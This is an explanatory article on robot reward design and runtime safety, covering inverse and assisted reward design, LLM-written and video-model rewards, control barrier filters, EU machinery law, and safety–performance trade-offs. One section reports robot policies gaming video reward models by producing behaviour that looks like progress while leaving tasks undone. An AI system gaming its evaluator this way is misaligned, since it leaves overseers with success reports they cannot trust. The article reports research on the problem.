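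In another problem, a demonstrator had avoided red cells on a grid, but the penalty for entering them was unknown. Even at λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because the white cells might carry a penalty too and the detour was longer. When Brown and colleagues scored policies relative to the demonstrator instead, the most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether. A "fully cautious" policy's behaviour therefore depends on whether the designer scores it relative to the demonstrator. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends the method to continuous movements and to settings where the effects of the robot's actions are not known in advance.

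BROIL answers the objection in principle, but a designer who cannot choose C still faces the hard choice of λ, the size of the tail and the probability of each reward. In the hospital, each value of λ is equivalent to a single penalty between 1,090 and 10,000. The method is more useful when a reward has many uncertain terms, because one setting then controls the caution about all of them.

Neither method can recover something missing from every candidate reward. If no candidate includes a term for passengers on a passing bus, every candidate gives those passengers no weight, so the candidates don't differ in a way that would make the robot cautious about them.

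### Showing the designer edge cases

A robot that can find situations where its plausible rewards disagree could also show them to the designer before anyone is at risk. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turn this into a repeated process:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a few situations.
2. The system infers a range of plausible true rewards, using the same formula as inverse reward design.
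3. It searches a simulator for the situation in which the designer's answer would be most informative.
4. The designer revises the reward to handle that situation, and the cycle repeats.

The third step measures doubt by entropy, H, which is zero when only one reward is plausible. The system chooses the situation with the largest expected drop,

H(now) − E[H(after the designer's answer)].

In the hospital example, the designer's uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The empty corridor at night would not reduce it, because both penalties lead to the same route there. The busy corridor could remove nearly all of it, provided the simulator showed the designer how often collisions happen there.

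He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane, with a reward made of six weighted terms. They compared the situations their system chose with random ones and with the most crowded ones. In tests with simulated designers, the system's choices led to better rewards. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

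They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. The system's choices led to the fewest failures on seven tests for problems such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The experts also saw problems that the tests did not detect, including several near misses. But the system can show only what its simulator contains, and here the other cars all drove at constant speed. A simulator would need to include a person under the car to reveal the Cruise problem.

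### How people tune rewards

Assisted design relies on people being able to write a good reward once they have seen the right situations. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that even this is difficult. In the researchers' survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world.

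The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did not do the task properly. Of the reward functions, 83% worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

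Most participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them points to match. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step, even though the points seem reasonable. The participant had judged each state separately, while the agent adds up points over the whole run. Only 30% of participants mentioned that points accumulate.

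Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards to a particular learning method. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement. Fifteen of them had rejected another reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. An engineer who changes the training settings of a working robot may therefore need to check the reward again.

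One grid world cannot show how often roboticists make such mistakes. But the grid world task had four numbers to set and a simple measure of success, while a reward for walking may have 19 terms and no agreed measure of harm.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do some of this trial and error. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists Eureka among the systems that prompt such a model to write reward code for each task. Eureka has the model write several reward functions, trains a policy in simulation with each, and compares the policies on a measure of success that a person supplies. The model then uses the training results to revise the best reward. DrEureka, from 2024, adds safety instructions to the prompt and has the model choose the ranges for domain randomisation, so that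 the policy can run on a real robot.

The search is faster than a person's, but it is still limited by the success measure. If that measure counts only deliveries, the search will favor a reward that produces quick deliveries and occasional collisions. Written code has a safety advantage because people can read it. An engineer can look for a collision term, see its weight and apply Knox and colleagues' checks. People can also inspect the success tests that ENPIRE's coding agents write.

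### Rewards read from video

Other systems replace the written formula with a neural network that takes a video of the robot and the instruction as input and returns a score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The network scores the end of each run from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

Such a network needs examples of failure, but public robot recordings mostly show successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by pairing videos with different instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Together with recordings of real failures, this produced about 45,000 training examples. Without the altered examples, the average error of their smaller model rose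 from 0.85 points to 1.45.

They then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A learned reward can therefore teach a real robot a simple task, although a person's judgement still worked better.

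### How often failure passes for success

Errors in the robot's favour matter most, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model giving yes-or-no verdicts labelled 8 of 18 failed runs as successes. *VLAW* reduced these errors by accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 80%.

Liang and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, using 27 video evaluators to score 1,117 recordings of real robots. Some failed runs looked much like successes, such as when the robot wiped with an empty gripper or put an object in the wrong place. Three evaluators gave half or more of these failures a score at least as high as a typical completed run's. The best evaluators, including Robometer and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did so for few of them.

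The evaluators were worse at noticing setbacks during a run, such as a dropped object. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best overall at judging from pairs of images whether a run was getting better or worse, but it caught only 36% of setbacks, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. When it saw the whole sequence, 74% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 24% of setbacks. A version of RoboReward caught 4%, though its final scores identified completed runs well. None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

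These figures describe robots that were under no pressure to score well with the evaluator, and training adds that pressure. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), when general-purpose models supply the reward, training mostly fails because the robot finds behaviour that looks like progress but leaves the task undone. The paper's own specialised model more often failed by giving scores too flat or noisy to learn from. *CriticHack* (2026) describes simulated tests in which a policy trains against a fixed video reward. In one task, the robot must open the middle of three drawers without pulling the upper one. Liang and colleagues report that such training can raise both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures, so an engineer who tracked only successes would see an improvement and miss the added failures.

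### Whether video rewards register harm

A robot can also do damage while completing its task. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, recorded a robot that had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high scores. In another video, nuts spilled beside a plate while the scores from two of the models kept rising.

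The way these models learn helps explain this. ReWiND is trained on successful demonstrations to give a score equal to the fraction of the video that has passed. A robot halfway through a familiar movement therefore scores about half, even if it has just knocked something over. Under RoboReward's scoring guide, scores depend only on the final state, so, like ENPIRE's success rates, they can miss harm done along the way.

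Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of real runs with people's. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52% to 62% for tasks with tools, where guessing would give 50%. People ranked runs on neatness and success as well as safety, so these figures don't show how well the models judge harm alone. Showing one model videos of real failures brought its scores closer to people's and reduced serious false positives. Tian and colleagues therefore want laboratories to publish the failures they often filter out. Such collections will still contain few serious injuries, because nobody can stage them.

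Even a video model that noticed every collision would have trouble penalizing collisions accurately enough. Suppose it gave the hospital robot 5 points for a delivery by either route and 1 point for a collision. The slow route would score only 0.004 points more per trip. If the model favored brisk movement by more than that on average, the robot would take the fast route. RoboReward's typical error, 0.67 points, is far larger than this margin. Using the model to produce a separate signal for collisions would keep them off the five-point scale used for deliveries, but the limit on that signal would still depend on how many collisions the model missed.

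## Protection outside the reward

A reward function influences a robot only through training. When a visitor steps in front of the hospital robot, its policy turns sensor readings into a speed, and most systems do not calculate a reward at that moment. The collision penalty has made some actions less likely, but it cannot block a bad one. Limits, tail measures and worst-case objectives also act only through training. They can make collisions rarer but cannot guarantee that the current trip will be safe, so many engineers add protection that works while the robot is running.

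### Filters, recovery policies and barriers

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those that look unsafe. The replacement may be a similar but safer action, such as moving at a lower speed, or it may come from a recovery policy, whose only task is to return the robot to a safe state. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses both. It searches for a safe action close to the proposed one and hands control to a fallback policy if it finds none.

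The filter needs a test of what counts as unsafe. A reachability value can provide one, and so can a control barrier function. The engineer defines a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Every action must then satisfy

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it must fall slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys this inequality stays safe, provided that the engineer's model of its motion is correct and an action that satisfies the inequality is always available.

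Suppose the hospital robot is moving at speed v towards a person standing d metres away, and can brake at up to b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/(2b).

If the robot accelerates at a, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows the result for v = 1 metre per second, b = 1 and α = 1.

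| Distance to the person | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2 | Speeding up by at most 1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 1 | Holding speed or slowing down |
| 1 m | 0.5 | Braking at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Braking at the maximum, 1 m/s² |

The filter brakes if the policy's action would hold the robot's speed when it is 1 metre away, but does nothing if the action already brakes harder than the filter requires. The parameter α controls how early the filter intervenes. Raising it to 2 would let the robot keep its full speed until it was 1 metre away.

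If a person steps out 40 cm ahead, h is already negative and the robot cannot stop in time, whatever the value of α. Only a lower speed past the doorway would prevent the collision. An engineer has to make the robot slow down there, using the reward, a speed limit, or a barrier that accounts for people the robot cannot see.

### How a filter changes the reward

A filter can save the designer from retuning a reward that already works. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns objects and sometimes drops them. Increasing the penalty for drops would have required tuning a difficult trade-off and retraining the policy for each object. Retraining takes 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for a wineglass. Training a filter on top of the finished policy took about four hours.

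*FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward. The policy trains with the filter in place, so it adapts to the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* also uses the same filter in training and in operation, and its policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

However, a policy that trains behind a filter may also come to depend on it. Suppose the hospital's designer sets C = 10,000. Without a filter, the robot takes the slow route and has a collision every 500 days. The designer then adds a filter that prevents 95% of collisions on either route and retrains the policy. The fast route now scores 9.5 points per trip and the slow one 7.995, so the robot switches to the fast route and has a collision every 100 days, five times as often as before the filter was added. Under the designer's penalty weight this is an improvement, because the time saved outweighs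 the extra collisions, but a hospital that bought the filter to reduce injuries would not expect more collisions.

Raising C above about 40,400 would send the robot back to the slow route. To get the same result, the designer could instead penalise each override by about 32 points, if the filter steps in on 1 fast trip in 20 and 1 slow trip in 500. The policy can also learn much more easily from this penalty, because a batch of 4,096 fast trips would contain about 205 overrides, while only about one batch in five would contain a collision.

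The drawback is that the robot learns to avoid whatever triggers the filter, dangerous or not. If most overrides in the fast corridor were false alarms caused by a shiny floor, the robot would give up its quicker route for little benefit.

Some filters are trained by reinforcement learning, so the designer must again choose a penalty for failure. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter loses a fixed number of points for a violation, loses more the further it changes the proposed action, and earns a bonus for leaving the action nearly unchanged. Suppose the filter loses 100 points for a violation and 2 for stepping in. On a single step, it gains by stepping in only when the risk of a violation is above 2%, so the designer's choice of penalties determines how much risk the filter allows.

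### A humanoid trained with a filter and run without one

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a filter with a penalty for needing it. During training, the filter trims only the part of the proposed velocity that breaks the barrier inequality. Because there is just one inequality, a short formula gives the corrected velocity, and the simulator doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The reward also gains a barrier term,

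r = min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1,

where v is the velocity the policy proposed, v_safe is the filter's version and ∇h·v is the rate at which h would change. Both parts are zero when the filter does nothing. Suppose a robot proposes to walk at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle half a metre away, with α = 1 and σ = 0.5. The filter allows 0.5 metres per second, and the barrier term is −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13.

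The first test used a simulated disc that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The barrier term had a weight of 100, while a collision subtracted 1 point, so nearly all the deterrent came from the barrier term. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
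| Barrier term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The second row is good evidence that policies can come to depend on a filter. When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than one trained without it. The barrier term corrected most of this. Without a filter at test time, the combined method was only 0.8 percentage points better than the barrier term alone, which could be chance. Its lead grew to about 4 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. The filter also prevented violations during training.

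Yang and colleagues describe the combined policy as having internalised safety, but switching off its filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. They did without a filter on a humanoid because noisy estimates of the robot's position make a run-time filter hard to use, and because the robot has limited computing power.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot with no filter. In one task, a camera located obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them even when commanded to walk into them. In the other, the barrier kept the swinging foot from hitting the next stair. The robot climbed steps 30 cm high without seeing them, whereas a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. They do not report how many hardware trials they ran, so these demonstrations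 cannot show how often the robot fails.

The mathematical result is also narrower than the demonstrations. It shows that a barrier designed for continuous motion nearly holds in a simulator with small time steps, if the robot moves at exactly the velocity it is told to. A walking humanoid doesn't follow velocity commands that exactly. The proof also applies only to filtered motion, so it doesn't cover a policy that runs without the filter.

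### SEVI and a USB plug

A filter matters most when the robot is still learning on real hardware. *SEVI*, published in October 2026, describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a motherboard. Unsafe events include pushing too hard and entering a forbidden area of the board.

The filter relies on a risk critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. Let c be 1 if the current step is a violation and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to match

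y = c + (1 − c)γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where Q is its own risk estimate for the next state and action. The factor (1 − c) stops the calculation at a violation, so one accident counts once.

Instead of giving only a risk, the critic outputs four numbers: m, ν, κ and β. The first gives the risk, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 50% when m is 0. The others describe how much evidence supports that estimate, and give an epistemic uncertainty of

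β / (ν(κ − 1)).

If β = 1 and κ = 3, for example, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν is 1 and 0.05 when ν is 10. During training, the critic's loss for a wrong prediction is larger if it assigned strong evidence to that prediction. In one check, the critic was trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one failure region, and its uncertainty fell as the amount of data increased.

At each step, the system works as follows:

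1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates its risk and uncertainty.
3. If the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty at least 0.45, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The task policy learns from the action that the robot actually carried out, using its usual reward.

The researchers chose the two thresholds from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Changing both by 20% altered the success rate by less than 5%.

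The recovery policy learned before the experiment from 200 recordings in which a person steered the arm back from the edge of failure. Letting it practise on the robot would have meant exploring where mistakes do damage. Its reward at each step is −Q, the negative of the predicted risk, and a separate term keeps it close to what the person did. The reward leaves out uncertainty. This is a weakness when the gate switches to the recovery policy because the risk estimate is unreliable, since the policy has learned to minimise that same estimate. Staying close to the human recordings offers some protection, but only in situations that resemble them.

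Each method had three training sessions of three hours on the real arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policies, each tested 50 times.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56 | 0.71 |
| Constraint penalties | 37 | 0.70 |
| Filter with a standard risk critic | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 | 0.66 |
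| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 0.83 |

The filters that intervened based on risk alone did little better than penalties, although they used the same recovery policy as the full method. Most of the gain came from also intervening when the critic's estimate was uncertain. Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the gap between 32 and 15 is much larger than the variation between sessions. The full method had 57% fewer unsafe events than the standard risk filter on the real arm, and 30% and 13% fewer in two simulated tasks.

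*SEVI* shows the learning curve for only one session. In that session, the recovery policy intervened less often as the task policy improved, even though the task policy's reward included no penalty for interventions. Discounting may have acted as a small penalty, because a recovery takes time and a later success is worth less.

*SEVI* states that it offers no formal guarantee. Fifteen events in three hours still averages one every 12 minutes, which is tolerable for a USB plug but would not be for contact with patients.

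### When the filter fails with the policy

A filter needs either a model of the robot or labelled examples of danger, and both may be wrong in the rare cases where the policy also fails. The hospital robot's barrier is based on braking at 1 metre per second squared. Suppose a wet floor halves that figure and a person steps out 60 cm ahead. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 50 cm, but the true distance is 1 metre, so the robot hits the person at about 0.6 metres per second.

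Learned filters have the same problem. *SEVI* reports that the share of unsafe runs its critic detected fell from 82% to 57% when unfamiliar objects were placed near the motherboard and the cable layout was changed. An uncertainty estimate should be most useful in such unfamiliar scenes, but it raised detection only from 54% to 57%. It did reduce false alarms, from 36% of safe runs to 9%.

A filter can also look better than it is when it and the policy fail from the same cause. The filter that prevents 95% of collisions would reduce the fast route's rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. But if a fifth of the collisions came from glare that blinded the one camera the policy and the filter share, the filter would prevent none of those. Even if it still stopped 95% of the rest, the rate would be about 1 in 4,200.

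An unreliable filter can still help, even though it cannot guarantee that an unreliable robot will be safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a learned filter with no formal guarantee greatly reduced violations while a simulated car was training. A filter also has an easier job than the policy because it does not have to complete the robot's task. Engineers can test it separately, give it its own sensor, such as a laser scanner that is unaffected by glare on a camera, and make it stop the robot if that sensor fails. Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled delivery robot, but a humanoid in mid-stride cannot stop safely and needs a recovery policy, which is harder to verify than a brake.

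### What standards and the law require

Safety rules for machines already favour this kind of separate protection. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers most robots sold in the EU, but not road vehicles or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Several of its requirements are relevant to robots that learn.

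| Requirement | What it means for a learning robot |
|---|---|
| Faults and errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A good average return is not evidence of compliance |
| The manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions, and learning must not change them in a hazardous way | A filter that keeps learning on the robot needs fixed outer limits |
| A "self-evolving" machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | Something must enforce that space on every run |
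| Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command | A filter that loses its sensor must stop the robot |

A learned reward could not meet these requirements by itself. It can make a policy less likely to take the robot outside its permitted space, but the manufacturer has to show that the robot will not leave that space. A reward is therefore better suited to shaping the robot's behavior within limits that another component enforces.

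The regulation allows that component to be learned. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets this wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general. But the regulation's list of definitions omits "self-evolving", so it is less clear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot is sold, as most walking policies trained in simulation do.

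Technical standards give more detail, and those for mobile and legged robots are unfinished.

| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as a hospital delivery robot | Final draft, awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, under review in June 2026 |

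The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates an earlier specification that limits force and pressure when a robot touches a person, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about humanoid law. A penalty on contact force can encourage a policy to stay below these limits. But the limits apply to every contact, and if the penalty is averaged, many soft contacts can offset one that exceeds a limit.

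ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO acknowledged when it proposed a new standard for self-balancing robots. Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work on the new standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable. That points to completion in mid-2028. ISO excludes non-industrial settings from the standard's scope, so it would not cover a humanoid working on a hospital ward. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for China to have its own standards in place by 2028.

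The European Commission also has yet to write the EU's specific requirements for AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these requirements from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

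Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue from a trade-union perspective that this leaves a two-year gap, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, where no record exists to show the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. But the data is kept only so that manufacturers can prove compliance to a national authority that asks for it, which would not help the driver.

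## What safety costs in typical performance

Most safeguards reduce a robot's points, speed or number of finished deliveries. The hospital robot gives up 2 of its 10 points per trip by taking the slow route, and avoids about one collision in every 1,000 trips. Whether a robot must give up performance to become safer depends partly on how good its policy was to begin with.

### The safety–performance frontier

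One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both safety and typical performance, and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A designer who starts from a policy on the frontier can gain safety only by giving up typical performance.

The table shows the hospital's options, including the very cautious third route and a robot that earns 0 points when it stays parked.

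| Behaviour | Points per trip | Collisions per million trips | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Slow route | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Slow route half the time, otherwise parked | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Third route | 1 | 5 | No |
| Always parked | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The third route gives up more earnings than its extra safety requires. A robot that makes half of its trips by the slow route and skips the rest is just as safe and earns four times as much.

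Avoiding a collision also loses more points as policies along the frontier get safer. Moving from the fast route to the slow one loses about 2,020 points for each collision avoided, while moving from the slow route to staying parked loses 800,000.

Some researchers reduce the trade-off between safety and reward to a single number. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) divides the percentage fall in cost (here, collisions) by the percentage fall in reward. The slow route has 99% fewer collisions than the fast route and earns 20% fewer points, so its ratio is about 5. A robot that took the slow route on only 1 trip in 20, and the fast route otherwise, would have the same ratio but only about 5% fewer collisions. The ratio therefore measures how efficiently a policy trades reward for safety, but not whether the policy is safe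 enough.

A designer can also set a safety limit first. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers only policies that meet the limit, and defines one as optimal if no other safe policy dominates it. With a limit of 1 collision in 10,000 trips, always taking the fast route would be ruled out, however many points it earned.

### Three conditions for a trade-off

The claim that safety always costs performance holds if three conditions are met:

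1. The policy is already on the frontier.
2. The robot works in the conditions it trained for.
3. Performance leaves out the downtime that failures cause.

Trained policies often fail the first condition. *SHAPO* (2026) modifies how a policy learns and tests the modification on a Lagrangian method with several starting values for the multiplier. The modification gave better combinations of return and cost in every case, so the original policies cannot all have been on the frontier.

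In the earlier *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an outdoor course, using the CVaR predicted by several distributional critics. When the critics disagree about an action, usually because the car has little experience with it, the predicted tail gets worse and the car avoids the action. The car also starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the critics become more confident.

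During training, the car failed twice, compared with four times under soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises average return. None of its failures happened above 2 metres per second, while two of those under SAC did. It also finished with a faster lap, 5.2 seconds against 5.9. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance, but the simulated tests, with five training runs per method, show the same pattern. The table shows average failures during training and final speeds.

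| Method | Car on flat ground: rollovers | Speed (m/s) | Half-cheetah: failures | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 152 | 7.67 |
| SAC with a safety critic that rejects risky actions | 245 | 5.91 | 63 | 5.12 |
| WCSAC, which uses CVaR with a simpler critic | 253 | 2.33 | 14 | 0.03 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 11 | 9.61 |

Stachowicz and Levine suggest that having fewer crashes helps the critic estimate returns for ordinary driving, because each crash is an unusually bad outcome that has a large effect on the critic's training.

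The results also suggest a trade-off between safety and performance. WCSAC made the half-cheetah much safer, but it hardly moved. Even RACER benefited from caution only up to a point. Training on about the worst 10% of outcomes improved both safety and speed compared with training on the average, but performance fell sharply when training used only the worst 5% or less.

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) found a similar benefit from moderate pessimism. They sorted each batch of 30 runs by total reward and used Wang's measure with β = 0.5 to give bad runs more influence on the policy. In five of six environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, their policies had higher total reward and lower cost (Safety Gym's measure of unsafe behavior) than two standard methods. In the sixth, β = 0.25 gave the same benefit.

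Part of this gain is automatic, because total reward subtracts a penalty for each unsafe event. A second experiment, which applied a separate cost limit, is more convincing because the pessimistic policies earned more task reward than the alternatives at the same cost level in every environment tested.

Markowitz and colleagues explain that learning from bad runs keeps the robot trying varied actions for longer, so it is less likely to settle on a mediocre policy early. It also focuses learning on the situations the robot handles worst. More varied actions can't be the whole explanation, since one of the other methods produced more variety but earned less reward. Raising β further eventually reduced reward.

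The trade-off is clearer in newer tests. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, methods that were more likely to produce a safe run generally earned much less reward. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

### Caution in unfamiliar conditions

The second condition fails whenever the real world differs from the simulator. Zeng and Dixit trained their four-legged robot to maximise average return while keeping its CVaR above a limit. The limit follows the policy's current value-at-risk, which is at least as high as its CVaR, so training continues to target the worst runs.

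In the unmodified simulator, a policy trained on the worst 25% of runs learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar return. Zeng and Dixit then tested PPO and five policies, each trained on a different share of the worst runs, from 5% to 75%, in eight modified simulators.

| Change in the simulator | Which policies did best |
|---|---|
| Drifting errors in speed readings | Cautious, with the worst-5% policy at nearly twice PPO's average and CVaR |
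| Commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | Cautious, again at nearly twice PPO's scores |
| Rough ground | Cautious |
| Random pushes | Cautious |
| Different friction | Worst 25% |
| Out-of-date sensor readings | Worst 25% |
| Different motor gain | PPO |
| A 20-degree slope | PPO |

The paper's headline result, nearly double PPO's performance, therefore holds in two of the eight tests. PPO did best in the two tests most like its training, which is consistent with the idea that caution helps mainly when conditions change.

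The real Go2 made 15 attempts with each of three policies on each surface. The grass was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Surface | Worst 5%: success, reward per second | Worst 25%: success, reward per second | PPO: success, reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Grass | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

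On flat ground, the most cautious policy earned 22% less reward per second than PPO with no gain in success rate, because no policy failed there. On the ramp, the middle policy had the highest success rate and reward. The two cautious policies showed a trade-off between success and reward only on the grass. The success rates are approximate, since 70% of 15 attempts is not a whole number, and the reward differences on the ramp and grass are small compared with the spread in rewards.

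### Counting the downtime

The hospital's 20% loss on the slow route assumes that the robots go straight back to work after a collision. Suppose instead that each collision stops all deliveries for D days while the hospital investigates. At 200 trips a day, the fast route gives 10,000 points in five days and then a stoppage, while the slow route gives 800,000 points in 500 days and then a stoppage. The average points per day are

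10,000 / (5 + D) for the fast route and 800,000 / (500 + D) for the slow one.

The two routes deliver the same amount when a collision stops deliveries for a time D of about 1.27 days, or roughly 30 hours. If the stoppage is longer, the slow route delivers more, even if the reward doesn't penalize the collision itself.

Real stoppages can last much longer. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after the San Francisco crash in 2023. Failures also interrupt learning on hardware, which may help explain why the version of SEVI with the fewest unsafe events also had the highest success rate.

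This argument works only if failures are frequent or lead to long interruptions. If the hospital resumed deliveries after an hour, the fast route would still earn about 24% more points per day, and the case for the slow route would rest on the harm to patients.

### Robots that slow down, refuse or freeze

Safeguards take up working time even when nothing goes wrong. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line without a fence. It slowed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when something entered an inner one. The robot made 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, averaging 172 seconds each. Without pauses and slowdowns, the average was 159 seconds, so the interruptions added about 8%. Some of that added time was spent loading and unloading materials, which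 would be necessary even without the safeguards.

*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that such slowdowns also make production times less predictable because they depend on where people happen to walk.

Caution can also keep a robot from attempting a task it could do, as sometimes happened when Schneider and colleagues' ANYmal faced a low step. Zeng and Dixit's most cautious policy failed to climb the ramp about 30% of the time. When they commanded full speed, the robot sometimes stayed on its feet but stopped advancing, including when a cone hidden in the grass trapped a foot.

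Among people, caution can lead to the freezing-robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, in a busy enough space, a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. A safe path usually exists because people make room for one another, but a planner that predicts each person's movement separately from the robot's doesn't account for this cooperation.

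Trautman tested cooperative and non-cooperative planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. The best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operator. Modelling people better therefore improved safety and removed a cause of freezing.

*HiCrowd* (2026) measures freezing as the percentage of time steps in which the robot's speed falls to zero. If only collisions were counted, a frozen robot would score extremely well.

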